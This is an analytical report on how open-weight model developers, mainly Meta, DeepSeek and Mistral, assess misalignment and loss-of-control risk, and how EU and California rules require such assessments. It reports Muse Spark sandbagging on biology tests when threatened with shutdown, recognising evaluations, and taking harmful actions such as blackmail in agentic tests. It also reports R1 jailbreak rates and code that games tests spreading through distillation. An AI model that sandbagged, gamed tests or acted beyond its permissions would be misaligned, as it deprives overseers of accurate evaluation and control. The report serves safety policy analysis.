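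The argument still depends on the model having performed as well as it could in the capability tests. Meta looked for deliberate underperformance and found Muse Spark capable of it. When told to do badly on biology and chemistry questions but answer general knowledge questions normally, the model scored about 32 percentage points lower on biology and chemistry and almost the same on general knowledge. A monitor that read its reasoning caught 91–94% of these cases, with a false alarm rate below 5%.

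Muse Spark rarely did this without being told to. Meta tested it under different levels of pressure, and at the highest level threatened to shut down any model that knew too much biology. The model's reasoning mentioned holding back in 15% of cases under that threat, up from 2% under the mildest pressure, and its average score fell by about four points. Apollo also found significant underperformance when it told the model how the results would affect deployment. In Meta's ordinary biology and chemistry tests, which had no such threats, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and its scores matched what Meta expected from comparable models.

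This is fairly good evidence that Muse Spark did not hide its knowledge of biology. It is weaker evidence about the coding and stealth tests that support the loss-of-control rating, because Meta looked for underperformance only in biology and chemistry. Muse Spark was also least likely to recognise a test in those areas. When Meta asked it directly whether a task was a test, it correctly identified 33% of the chemical and biological tasks, compared with 66% of the loss-of-control tasks. Meta also acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests cannot rule this out.

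Meta's concern about agentic misalignment was also limited because Meta AI did not use Muse Spark as an autonomous agent. An assistant that cannot send email, for example, cannot use it for blackmail. Meta took this reasoning further with Muse Spark Contemplating and did not repeat the tests of AI research and covert action, because a chat interface gave the model no tools for such work.

"Moderate or lower" was a defensible rating for a hosted assistant in April 2026. Muse Spark's abilities fell well short of Meta's levels of concern in most tests, and Meta could monitor the model and switch it off. Muse Spark received this rating even though the tests found several harmful tendencies. Meta judged that the model was too weak and too restricted for them to matter much, but publishing the weights would have removed the restrictions.

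### Which risk stood in the way of open weights

According to Meta's published ratings, chemical and biological risk was the obstacle to releasing Muse Spark's weights. Meta rated loss of control as a moderate risk before any safeguards, so its framework would not have prevented an open release on that ground. The biological rating fell only because of refusals and user monitoring, and Meta could not have relied on either after publishing the weights.

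Meta also left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. An open release would therefore have needed another, probably stricter, assessment.

Meta could have argued for release on the basis of marginal risk. It compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on problems that normally hold up someone trying to build a chemical or biological weapon. The strongest of them scored 56% on biological threats, compared with Muse Spark's 50%, and matched its 92% on carrying out an attack. Muse Spark had a clear lead only on chemical threats, at 67% to 53%. It might have passed the test OpenAI applied to gpt-oss, which was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. But under Meta's revised framework, other companies' models cannot raise the baseline, and Meta rated Muse Spark High.

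The ratings do not prove that biology was Meta's reason for keeping the weights private. Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model almost three weeks before the date of its safety report, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), and Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Meta also has a commercial reason to keep its best models closed, since it now charges developers for access to them.

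Later versions have made an open release of the main model harder to justify. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the challenges in a standard hacking test, up from 65.4%, which gave Meta a cybersecurity concern in addition to the biological one. Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August. In late August, the AI model directory LLM Reference still listed it as proprietary, with its weights not released.

### Muse Glimmer's inferred rating

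Meta did release Muse Glimmer as an open model, alongside Zuckerberg's manifesto on 10 August. Meta built it for autonomous agents that run on a personal computer. It can plan long tasks, use other software and recover from errors. Its language model takes up less than 20 gigabytes when compressed.

In the Hugging Face card, Meta states that Muse Glimmer does not count as "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed its risks anyway, "as a matter of prudence", but tested it only in biology and chemistry. Muse Glimmer scored below both Muse Spark and the open model Kimi K3 on all six knowledge and troubleshooting tests in the card. Meta argues that a model weaker than existing open models is unlikely to enable new threats. This argument uses the marginal-risk comparison that the framework had excluded. However, Meta also ran its tests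 of the practical obstacles to an attack and again found moderate or lower risk. Meta does not mention malicious fine-tuning in the card, though it promises to do this for open-weight models that fall under the framework.

The card's only argument about loss of control is that Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark, which was rated moderate or lower, and therefore deserves the same rating.

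This works reasonably well for capabilities. A distilled model (the student) is seldom more skilled overall than the larger model it learned from (the teacher). If Muse Spark could not outpace Meta's researchers or evade a monitor, Muse Glimmer probably can't either. But a "broadly weaker" model can still be better at some things. Muse Spark failed some loss-of-control tests because it gave up early or dropped one of its two tasks, and Meta trained Muse Glimmer specifically to persist through long tasks. Meta could have checked whether this training made a difference by rerunning SHADE-Arena.

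The argument does not work for tendencies, because being less capable does not make a model more honest or more willing to accept correction. One test in the card, which measures whether a model reveals personal information where it does not belong, illustrates this. Muse Glimmer did so for 26% of the information tested, Google's Gemma4-31B for 12%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B for 53%, although the latter two are open models of similar size and broadly similar ability to Muse Glimmer. The models' scores in mathematics or coding would not have predicted these figures.

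Tendencies also changed sharply within the Muse family:

| Model | Honesty on MASK | Harmful action in the agentic misalignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 89.1% | 47.7% |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 82.5% | Not reported |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 95.7% | 1.1% |
| Muse Glimmer | Not reported | Not reported |

Muse Spark Contemplating, which reasons for longer than Muse Spark, was less honest under pressure. Muse Spark 1.1 is more capable than the original and behaved far better. Meta could only learn how each model behaved by testing it.

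A student model can also behave better than its teacher. On the privacy test, Muse Spark revealed 78% of the information in at least one inappropriate setting, compared with 26% for Muse Glimmer, which Meta trained to share less. This is a large improvement if Meta scored both models in the same way. But a student may also acquire a fault its teacher did not have, for instance from the extra training that turns it into an agent.

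Even if Muse Glimmer had inherited Muse Spark's tendencies exactly, that would not be reassuring. The card bases the rating on Muse Spark 1.0, which took harmful action in nearly half of the agentic misalignment scenarios. Meta could set that result aside in April because it was not using the model as an agent. Four months later, it released Muse Glimmer, which is meant to be used as an agent and which people can run on their own computers, where Meta cannot monitor it. The circumstances that helped to justify Muse Spark's rating therefore do not apply to Muse Glimmer.

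In July, Meta described agentic misalignment as directly relevant to Muse Spark 1.1 because the API allowed developers to build agents, and it tested the model again. Meta could easily have tested Muse Glimmer in August too, because the test has only 234 scenarios and the model runs on a single consumer graphics card.

Besides reporting privacy scores, Meta says in the card that it evaluated whether Muse Glimmer asks for confirmation before doing something irreversible and whether it stays within the limits set by the software around it. Both behaviors directly affect whether people can keep control of an agent, but the card includes no results for either. Meta recommends that users add their own safeguards, such as having a person approve irreversible actions. It also set the model up to always reason in writing before it answers, so users can monitor that reasoning.

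Many people now depend on those choices. Hugging Face counted about 137,000 downloads of the compressed version in one month. Meta's list of intended uses includes generating training data for other models and judging their answers, so an unwanted tendency in Muse Glimmer could also affect those models, even if their users don't know Muse Glimmer was involved.

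## What DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish with their weights

Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they publish much less about safety than OpenAI or Meta. DeepSeek has published one detailed safety report, on its R1 model, and every test in it concerns harmful content. It released the far stronger V4 with a long technical report and a model card, but neither includes safety test results.

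### What DeepSeek tested in R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, and Nature published a paper on the model in September. The January version of the paper had no safety section. DeepSeek added one during peer review, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) opens it by acknowledging that open sharing "introduces potential risks of misuse".

DeepSeek tested R1 both on its own and with the filter that protects the company's chatbot. The filter checks each conversation against a list of keywords. If the conversation contains one, the filter sends it to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which checks R1's answer against 11 safety standards, and the service can then retract the answer. Anyone who downloads the weights gets R1 without the filter.

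| Test | R1 with the filter | R1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average safety score on six public benchmarks | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Safety score on HarmBench, one of the six | 89.3% | 35.0% |
| Safety score across 50 languages | 85.9% | 74.2% |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions | 8.5% | 25.2% |
| Unsafe answers when a jailbreak accompanies the question | 4.3% | 85.9% |

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from discrimination to drug trafficking, and translated them into English, which made 1,120 questions in all. It used GPT-4o to classify each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. For the last test in the table, DeepSeek combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak prompts.

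When questions included a jailbreak, R1 gave unsafe answers 20 times as often without the filter as with it. The filter worked mostly through refusals, since the service rejected 87.3% of those questions. DeepSeek advises companies that run their own copies to install a similar filter. This is sensible for companies that want to prevent misuse, but an attacker would leave the filter out.

V3 and R1 started from the same base model and differ only in their later training, yet jailbreaks drew unsafe answers from V3 less often than from R1, at 36.4% of the time. The figures measure refusals, not aims, but they show how far two closely related models can differ in behaviour. A developer that tests one model and assumes a related one behaves similarly, as Meta did when it rated Muse Glimmer, could be badly wrong.

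DeepSeek's tests cover deception only as something a person might ask R1 to help with. None of them gives R1 a reason of its own to mislead the user. One of the filter's standards is slightly more relevant to misalignment because it forbids R1 to invent actions it cannot perform, such as sending an email, but DeepSeek does not report how often R1 broke that rule. It also does not report any test of whether R1 resists shutdown, copies itself or behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

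Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek discusses one kind of misalignment, reward hacking, but as an engineering problem. When it trained the model to reason, it avoided using a neural network to score the answers, because a model can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes instead of solving the task. The safety report contains no test of how often the finished model cheats on tasks with an obvious loophole, though that would have been a natural next step.

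The main comparisons in the safety report also came too late to influence the release. DeepSeek took most of the public benchmark scores from an independent website in April 2025, and it compared R1 throughout with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February. DeepSeek may have run other tests before releasing R1 in January, but it does not describe any. It also released six smaller models, made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The safety report does not cover these models, though DeepSeek published their scores in mathematics, science and coding.

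### The documents for V3.2 and V4

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety evaluations in anything the company published with the model. The article said that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results, and that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. It still argued that skipping the tests was extremely irresponsible, because a model will eventually cross a dangerous threshold. It gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model whose ability to produce child sexual abuse material was discovered only after its release. The model was later withdrawn from its official source, but copies still circulate.

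The model card that DeepSeek (2026) issued for V4 in April describes the model's architecture, licence, uses and training data, but has no section on risks or tests. The omission may be because the card's headings closely match the documentation form in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That form covers technical facts for regulators and for companies that build on the model, while the code deals with severe risks in a separate chapter. DeepSeek's card for V3.2 has the same kind of entries on deployment and data.

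The card also shows that DeepSeek keeps little control over the weights. People who use V4 through the API must accept the company's terms of service, but for people who download it, the acceptable-use entry refers only to the MIT License, which allows almost anything. DeepSeek intends V4 for answering questions and for "general agent tasks", in which the model takes actions.

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is much more detailed, but its evaluations cover knowledge, reasoning, long documents, writing, search, office work and programming. Its few remarks on unwanted behaviour come from judgements of the model's usefulness. In a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for programming, 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model and another 39% leaned towards yes. Respondents also mentioned trivial mistakes, misread instructions and occasional overthinking.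 Human judges found that the model sometimes ignored formatting requirements in the office tasks.

This was a preview of V4, and previews often have incomplete documentation. But companies usually call a release a preview because they can still change it, and DeepSeek published the weights with this one, so it could change only later versions.

### How V4's training could spread a fault

The technical report contains a good deal that a safety tester would want to know. DeepSeek did not train V4's abilities all at once. It trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics, programming and agent work, and then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. During this stage, the final model (the student) writes its own answers and learns to bring its choice of words closer to what the relevant specialist (the teacher) would have chosen. DeepSeek minimises

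L = w₁ × D₁ + w₂ × D₂ + … + wₙ × Dₙ,

where each D measures how far the student's word probabilities differ from those of one teacher, and each w is the importance DeepSeek gives that teacher. L reaches zero when the student matches its teachers exactly.

This formula does not distinguish a teacher's skills from its faults. If the programming specialist had learned to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, the student would bring the formula's value closer to zero by doing the same. Less visible preferences could also spread this way, as in the owl experiment described earlier, because DeepSeek's specialists and final model seem to share a base model.

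For tasks with no simple right answer, DeepSeek also used V4 to judge its own answers during training. It gave the model written criteria and trained it to judge better, which the company says needed only a small set of human annotations. But if the model came to favour flattering answers, it might also score them highly, and there would be fewer human judgements to correct it.

These faults are possible, but no one has shown that V4 has them. DeepSeek could have tested each specialist for them before combining the specialists, when a fault would have been easier to trace. Its agents practise in a system that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated computing environments at a time and records every command and its result. DeepSeek uses these records to resume interrupted work and replay past sessions. It could also search them for agents that interfered with other programs, tried to leave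 their environment or tampered with a test, and publish how often this happened.

### Reports from four other developers

Other Chinese developers published no more about misalignment than DeepSeek did at the time. The table covers technical reports that Moonshot, Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba and Xiaomi published between R1's release in January 2025 and its appearance in Nature that September.

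| Developer | Technical report | Published safety tests | Tests of the model's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Automated attack prompts on subjects such as crime, misinformation and privacy | None |
| Z.AI | GLM-4.5 | SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, privacy and mental health | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | None | None |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B | None | None |

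Like DeepSeek's jailbreak test, Moonshot's test measures how well the model resists people's attempts to get harmful answers. In SafetyBench, by contrast, the model chooses the safest of several given answers, so a high score shows that it can recognise safe behaviour but not that it would behave safely itself.

Alibaba published one result that comes close to measuring a propensity. It asked Qwen3 questions with false premises to see whether the model would point out the error or invent an answer. Like the factual questions in OpenAI's gpt-oss card, these can show what a model tends to do when it has no good answer.

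All four companies have since released much stronger models, so the table shows what was normal in 2025, not how safe Kimi K3.1 Pro or the latest Qwen and MiMo models are. Z.AI has changed its practice and released GLM-5.3 in stages, though it cited dual use rather than misalignment as the reason.

### What the Chinese commitments and frameworks ask for

Chinese developers have both official and expert guidance on loss of control. In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, published voluntary AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies initially signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers and to be more open about their safety practices. R1's safety report is consistent with both promises, but the V4 model card, published 16 months after the commitments, does not mention them.

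Zhipu, like Meta, signed the international commitments that governments and companies agreed to in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to publish a framework for managing such risks.

The Chinese government's main advisory document is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. China's most influential AI standards body wrote it to guide future standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern in it about abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The two concerns are separate, as they were in the Singapore research agenda. The first version, from 2024, partly connected them with a warning that security flaws in a foundation model can pass to the models others build from it. A hidden goal could also pass to those models.

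The framework's language on loss of control is stronger than anything in OpenAI's or Meta's policies. It warns that AI might become self-aware, escape human control and seek outside resources to replicate itself. China Daily (2025) reports that version 2.0 adds a principle about trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the internet regulator's website that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

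SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note by a European office that monitors Chinese standards, adds that the new version makes technical recommendations for every stage of an AI system's life, so a developer could consult the framework when preparing a release. But it is a guide to future standards and does not oblige a company to run a particular test or publish the result. DeepSeek's V4 card mentions neither this framework nor the AIIA commitments.

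The most specific guidance comes from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai laboratory wrote with Concordia AI. The laboratory applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), published in July of that year. For each danger, its researchers considered where people would deploy the model, where the threat would come from, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. They tested models in seven areas:

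- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that escapes human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The last four all concern what AI systems themselves might do. The researchers used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks they considered intolerable. Of the Chinese documents, this framework comes closest to addressing misalignment, and it does so with tests. Oddly, the later recommendations for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI also helped write, leave loss of control out of the risks to identify.

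The laboratory continued this work in a second report with the same title, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). It added a scenario in which a model tries to replicate itself with limited resources, and it monitored OpenClaw, an open-source agent, interacting with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It also tested ways to reduce the risks it found.

So far, the Shanghai laboratory has mainly used the framework to evaluate other developers' models, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1 after their release. Z.AI has come closest to applying such guidance to its own release, because its staged release of GLM-5.3 resembles what the laboratory and Concordia AI recommend for models in the yellow zone. None of the DeepSeek documents discussed here sets a yellow or red line that would have stopped the release of V4.

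### Did DeepSeek test and not publish?

The results may be missing because DeepSeek did not run the tests, ran them but kept the results private, or judged that its models were not yet dangerous enough to need them. The evidence for these explanations differs between harmful content and misalignment.

DeepSeek very likely tested V4 for harmful content. China requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to assess their security and register them with the authorities, and these assessments concentrate on what the chatbot will write. The R1 paper also shows that DeepSeek already had its own test questions, jailbreak prompts and automated judge, and running V4 through them would have taken little effort. DeepSeek therefore probably had such results and left them out of the V4 documents.

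The only positive evidence of unpublished misalignment tests is a newspaper report based on anonymous sources. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a South China Morning Post story that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. They could not give its scope or date, and attempts to get a comment from DeepSeek failed. The term "frontier risks" often includes self-replication and deception, but it can also mean only weapons and hacking. Even if the story is accurate, it does not establish that DeepSeek tested V3.2 or V4, or that it checked whether the models had aims of their own.

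DeepSeek has a plausible reason to keep such results private. Sarah Sun, who heads the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, told reporters that American companies publish risk assessments partly because the assessments help them raise money. Reporting a dangerous capability may make an American developer look advanced and responsible. In China, Sun said, a model with known risks has more trouble winning acceptance from regulators and investors.

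This cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek reported that jailbreaks drew unsafe answers from R1 86% of the time. It did so in a journal paper, whose reviewers could ask for more information, and it could also report that the filter reduced the figure to 4%. DeepSeek would have no similar reassurance to offer about a bad result on self-replication or deception in an open-weight model. Such a result would be more embarrassing to publish and harder to fix.

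DeepSeek may also have thought the tests unnecessary. V4's technical report offers some support for this, because DeepSeek estimates there that the model's reasoning is about three to six months behind the best closed models. If that is right, other companies would discover a new danger in their own models first. But DeepSeek does not make this argument in the report or the model card, and a model that trails the best ones can still be dangerous. DeepSeek says that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, outperforms GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests, and OpenAI had treated GPT-5, an earlier model, as High in biology since August 2025.

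Meta's results from the same month as V4's release also support this. An open model in its comparison did better on biological threats than Muse Spark, which Meta rated High. By April 2026, then, a developer could no longer assume it knew whether a leading open model would be rated High without testing it, though none of this proves that V4 would have been.

The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous is even less convincing when applied to its tendencies. DeepSeek's engineers were already using V4 to write code, so a fault in it could reach its successors long before any model could escape human control. Testing for such faults need not be expensive. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun AI, a small Beijing group, took three weeks in October 2026 to test V4.1 Flash for resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour, using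 only the public API.

The documents would look the same whether DeepSeek ran no misalignment tests or ran them privately, so they cannot show which happened. DeepSeek has published far more sensitive numbers about R1, and it could answer this question without revealing anything useful to an attacker by publishing which behaviours it tested before release, when it tested them and the rates it found.

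## Rules that call for a loss-of-control assessment: Mistral, Google and xAI

China's guidance on loss of control does not require any developer to test for it. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most advanced models to assess the severe risks their models create, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control among those risks. California passed a narrower law in September 2025. Both laws cover open-weight models, but only those trained with a great deal of computing power. Developers submit the EU assessment to a regulator and do not necessarily publish it.

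### How an open model loses its exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform many kinds of task. Their developers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risks".

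An open-weight model classified as having systemic risk loses the exemption, but the safety duties that come with the classification matter more. Article 55 requires developers of such models, open or closed, to evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The exempted duties are paperwork, and none of them would make a developer look for misalignment. Open-weight developers whose models aren't classified this way therefore have none of the safety duties.

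A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer whose model crosses this threshold must notify the Commission. When notifying, the developer may argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests, or that the model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities, according to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, as the compliance company Dastra notes.

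### Open models below the compute line

A common estimate of the computation used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

Tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. Each active weight takes about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training adjusts the weights. Many recent models activate only some of their weights for each token, so training them takes much less computation than their total size suggests. The table applies the formula to figures that the developers have published.

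| Open-weight model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |

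These estimates leave out later training stages such as reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek's R1, which shares V3's base model, would have crossed the threshold only if those later stages had used twice as much computation as all its earlier training. Llama 4 Maverick used about a seventeenth of the computation of the older Llama 3.1 405B. In Meta's own comparison, Maverick scored below 50% for honesty under pressure, and the presumption would not have required Meta to assess that tendency.

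The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter worried instead that the threshold would soon cover too many models. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, but some estimates put hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to consider measures of capability. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

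Both complaints can be right, because computation is only a rough guide to a model's capability and a worse one to its tendencies. Raising the threshold would exempt more open models from testing, and a threshold based on capability would still miss a modestly capable model that plants security holes in thousands of companies' software. The number of people who depend on a model would be a better basis for requiring tests for that kind of harm. An annex to the Act lets the Commission consider the number of registered users when it designates a model, but people who download weights do not have to register.

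### What signatories of the Code must assess

Developers can show they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Signatories must assess four risks for every model in the class: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

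The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It names misalignment as a possible cause, along with deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. A signatory must therefore assess more than the risk of people misusing the model.

When signatories look for sources of risk, they must also consider the model's propensities. The Code's list includes:

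- misalignment with human intent or human values
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive
- a tendency to invent facts or obscure sources
- "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's legal interests
- harmful resistance to changes in its goals
- collusion with other AI systems

Some of these cover ordinary faults, such as discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. Others fit the hidden goals and colluding copies discussed in earlier sections.

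Before placing a model on the market, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The analysis must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and state-of-the-art evaluations suited to the risk, which may measure capabilities, propensities or effects. Signatories must also consider whether results would hold outside the test. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms.

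Propensities matter less when the signatory decides how much risk to accept. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, but it "may additionally incorporate" propensities. A developer could measure a model's dishonesty, report it to the regulator and still base its decision on capabilities alone. The invented model Alder, which failed Meta's honesty limit but was too weak for the limit to apply, could also pass under such tiers.

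The required safety margin makes this less likely. It has to allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people might switch off. A developer that took the margin seriously would not rate Alder only by its test score.

The developer submits the results to the Commission's AI Office in a Model Report, explaining why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would fail. The developer includes all the relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also describes how it intends the model to behave, so the AI Office can compare the results with that description. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time of release, but it can allow a signatory acting in good faith 15 more business days if they provide an interim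 version.

### How the Code applies to published weights

The Code treats the way a developer distributes a model as a possible source of risk, though it has no separate chapter for open models. Safeguards must suit the form of release and withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks. The Code suggests, among other safeguards, withholding the weights at first and widening access as monitoring results come in. Signatories must protect a model against theft only until they publish its weights.

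Monitoring continues after release. A developer that does not host every copy can still watch public forums and code repositories, offer rewards for reported faults, open anonymous reporting channels and support outside research. If it also runs its own service with the model, it must monitor the model there. This helps with an open release because a fault that appears in the hosted version will probably exist in unmodified downloads too, but the developer learns nothing from it about copies that others have retrained.

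The Code's remedies suit open-weight models less well. If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. Withdrawal and recall do not work once the weights are public, so the developer has to rely mostly on the assessment before release, whereas for a hosted model it could also rely on monitoring and withdrawal. The Code leaves each developer to account for this when setting its safety margin.

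### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Google, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties and measures that it said went far beyond the Act. None of the major Chinese developers appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories.

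A developer that refuses to sign still has to meet the duties in the Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, and its 2026 framework, which has a chapter on loss of control, could be part of its evidence. DeepSeek can also either sign or show compliance another way for any model it offers in the EU that counts as posing systemic risk.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance, including the first R1 and the Llama 3 and 4 families.

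Reports on evaluation awareness or covert sabotage are of little use to the AI Office unless it has experts who can judge the quality of the experiments. In their statement on the finished Code, the chairs recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and changing its recruitment rules to attract leading specialists.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The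 last two do not require a malicious person. The definition also suits open-weight models because it mentions users, who are often the only ones in control of such models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. However, the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and its definition of catastrophe excludes most of the harm a model might do by quietly writing bad code.

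### Mistral Large 4 and the framework Mistral promised

When Mistral joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024, it promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Google, xAI and much smaller developers such as Magic and Naver, but not Mistral. A framework would have required Mistral to describe a capability that would make it withhold a model's weights. Its chief executive had said he did not expect to find such a capability.

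Mistral launched its largest model, Mistral Large 4, as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and said the weights would follow at the end of the month. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that in the meantime Mistral tested the model with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities. This resembles the staged access the Code suggests. Mistral published the weights on 29 October.

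The main evidence of safety in Mistral's announcement of the open release is that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. These figures come from three public sets of harmful requests, and they apply only until someone retrains the model.

A refusal rate also reveals little about how the model behaves during legitimate work. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some customers already use the model for automated penetration testing, in which agents look for ways to break into the customer's own applications. Such an agent might find a password that also opens a supplier's system. The customer's task is lawful, so there is no malicious request to refuse. A relevant test of the model's propensity to exceed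 its permission would repeat this scenario many times and count how often the model used the password to enter the supplier's system.

The EU duties would cover this question if Large 4 poses systemic risk, which seems likely from the hardware. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. If each performed 10^15 useful operations per second, or about 40% of its theoretical maximum, the time needed to reach the European line would be

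10^25 ÷ (3,800 × 10^15) = 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days.

Large 4 therefore probably exceeds the threshold unless its training took less than a month. Reaching California's threshold on the same processors would have taken about ten months.

In October, between the preview and the open release, Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and its score on a test of coding in a terminal rose from 28% to 41%. A signatory that deliberately makes a material change to a model's capabilities has to complete a new risk assessment before offering the changed version. If Large 4 is in the class, Mistral would also have needed to finish a new assessment, including the part on loss of control, before 29 October.

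If Mistral has classified it correctly, the open-weight Large 3, released in December 2025, has fewer safety duties than the Act would give its older and less capable predecessor, Large 2. In a legal register of its models, Mistral labels Large 3 a "General Purpose AI Model", without the words "with systemic risk". Epoch AI had placed Large 2 above the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, as LexisNexis reported. Both classifications can be correct, because Large 3 takes less compute to train per token. Large 2 uses all of its 123 billion weights for every token and would cross the threshold after training on about 14 trillion tokens, while Large 3 activates about 39 billion in its language model and would need about 43 trillion.

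### Google's framework and the Gemma models

Google has one of the more developed published approaches to models that conceal their aims. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* addresses deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developer wants only because doing so serves some other goal. Google added this in February 2025 and kept it in version 3 that September. According to a footnote, the framework covers agents that are "potentially misaligned and can become difficult to control", with a risk of severe harm.

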